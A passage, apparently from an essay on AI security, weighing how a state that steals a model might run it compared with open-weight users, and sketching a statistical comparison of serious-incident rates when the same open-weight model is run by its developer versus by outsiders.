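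Other differences favour the thief. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to one model, whereas many open-weight users are small companies or individuals. The stolen model might also be more capable, which would make it more useful but could make its mistakes more serious.

A better test would compare the same open-weight model run by its developer and by outsiders on the same kinds of task. It would not need the years of data that fatal air accidents require. Suppose the model caused one serious incident per 10,000 tasks when its developer ran it and two when outsiders did. With 200,000 tasks in each group, the expected counts would be 20 and 40, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
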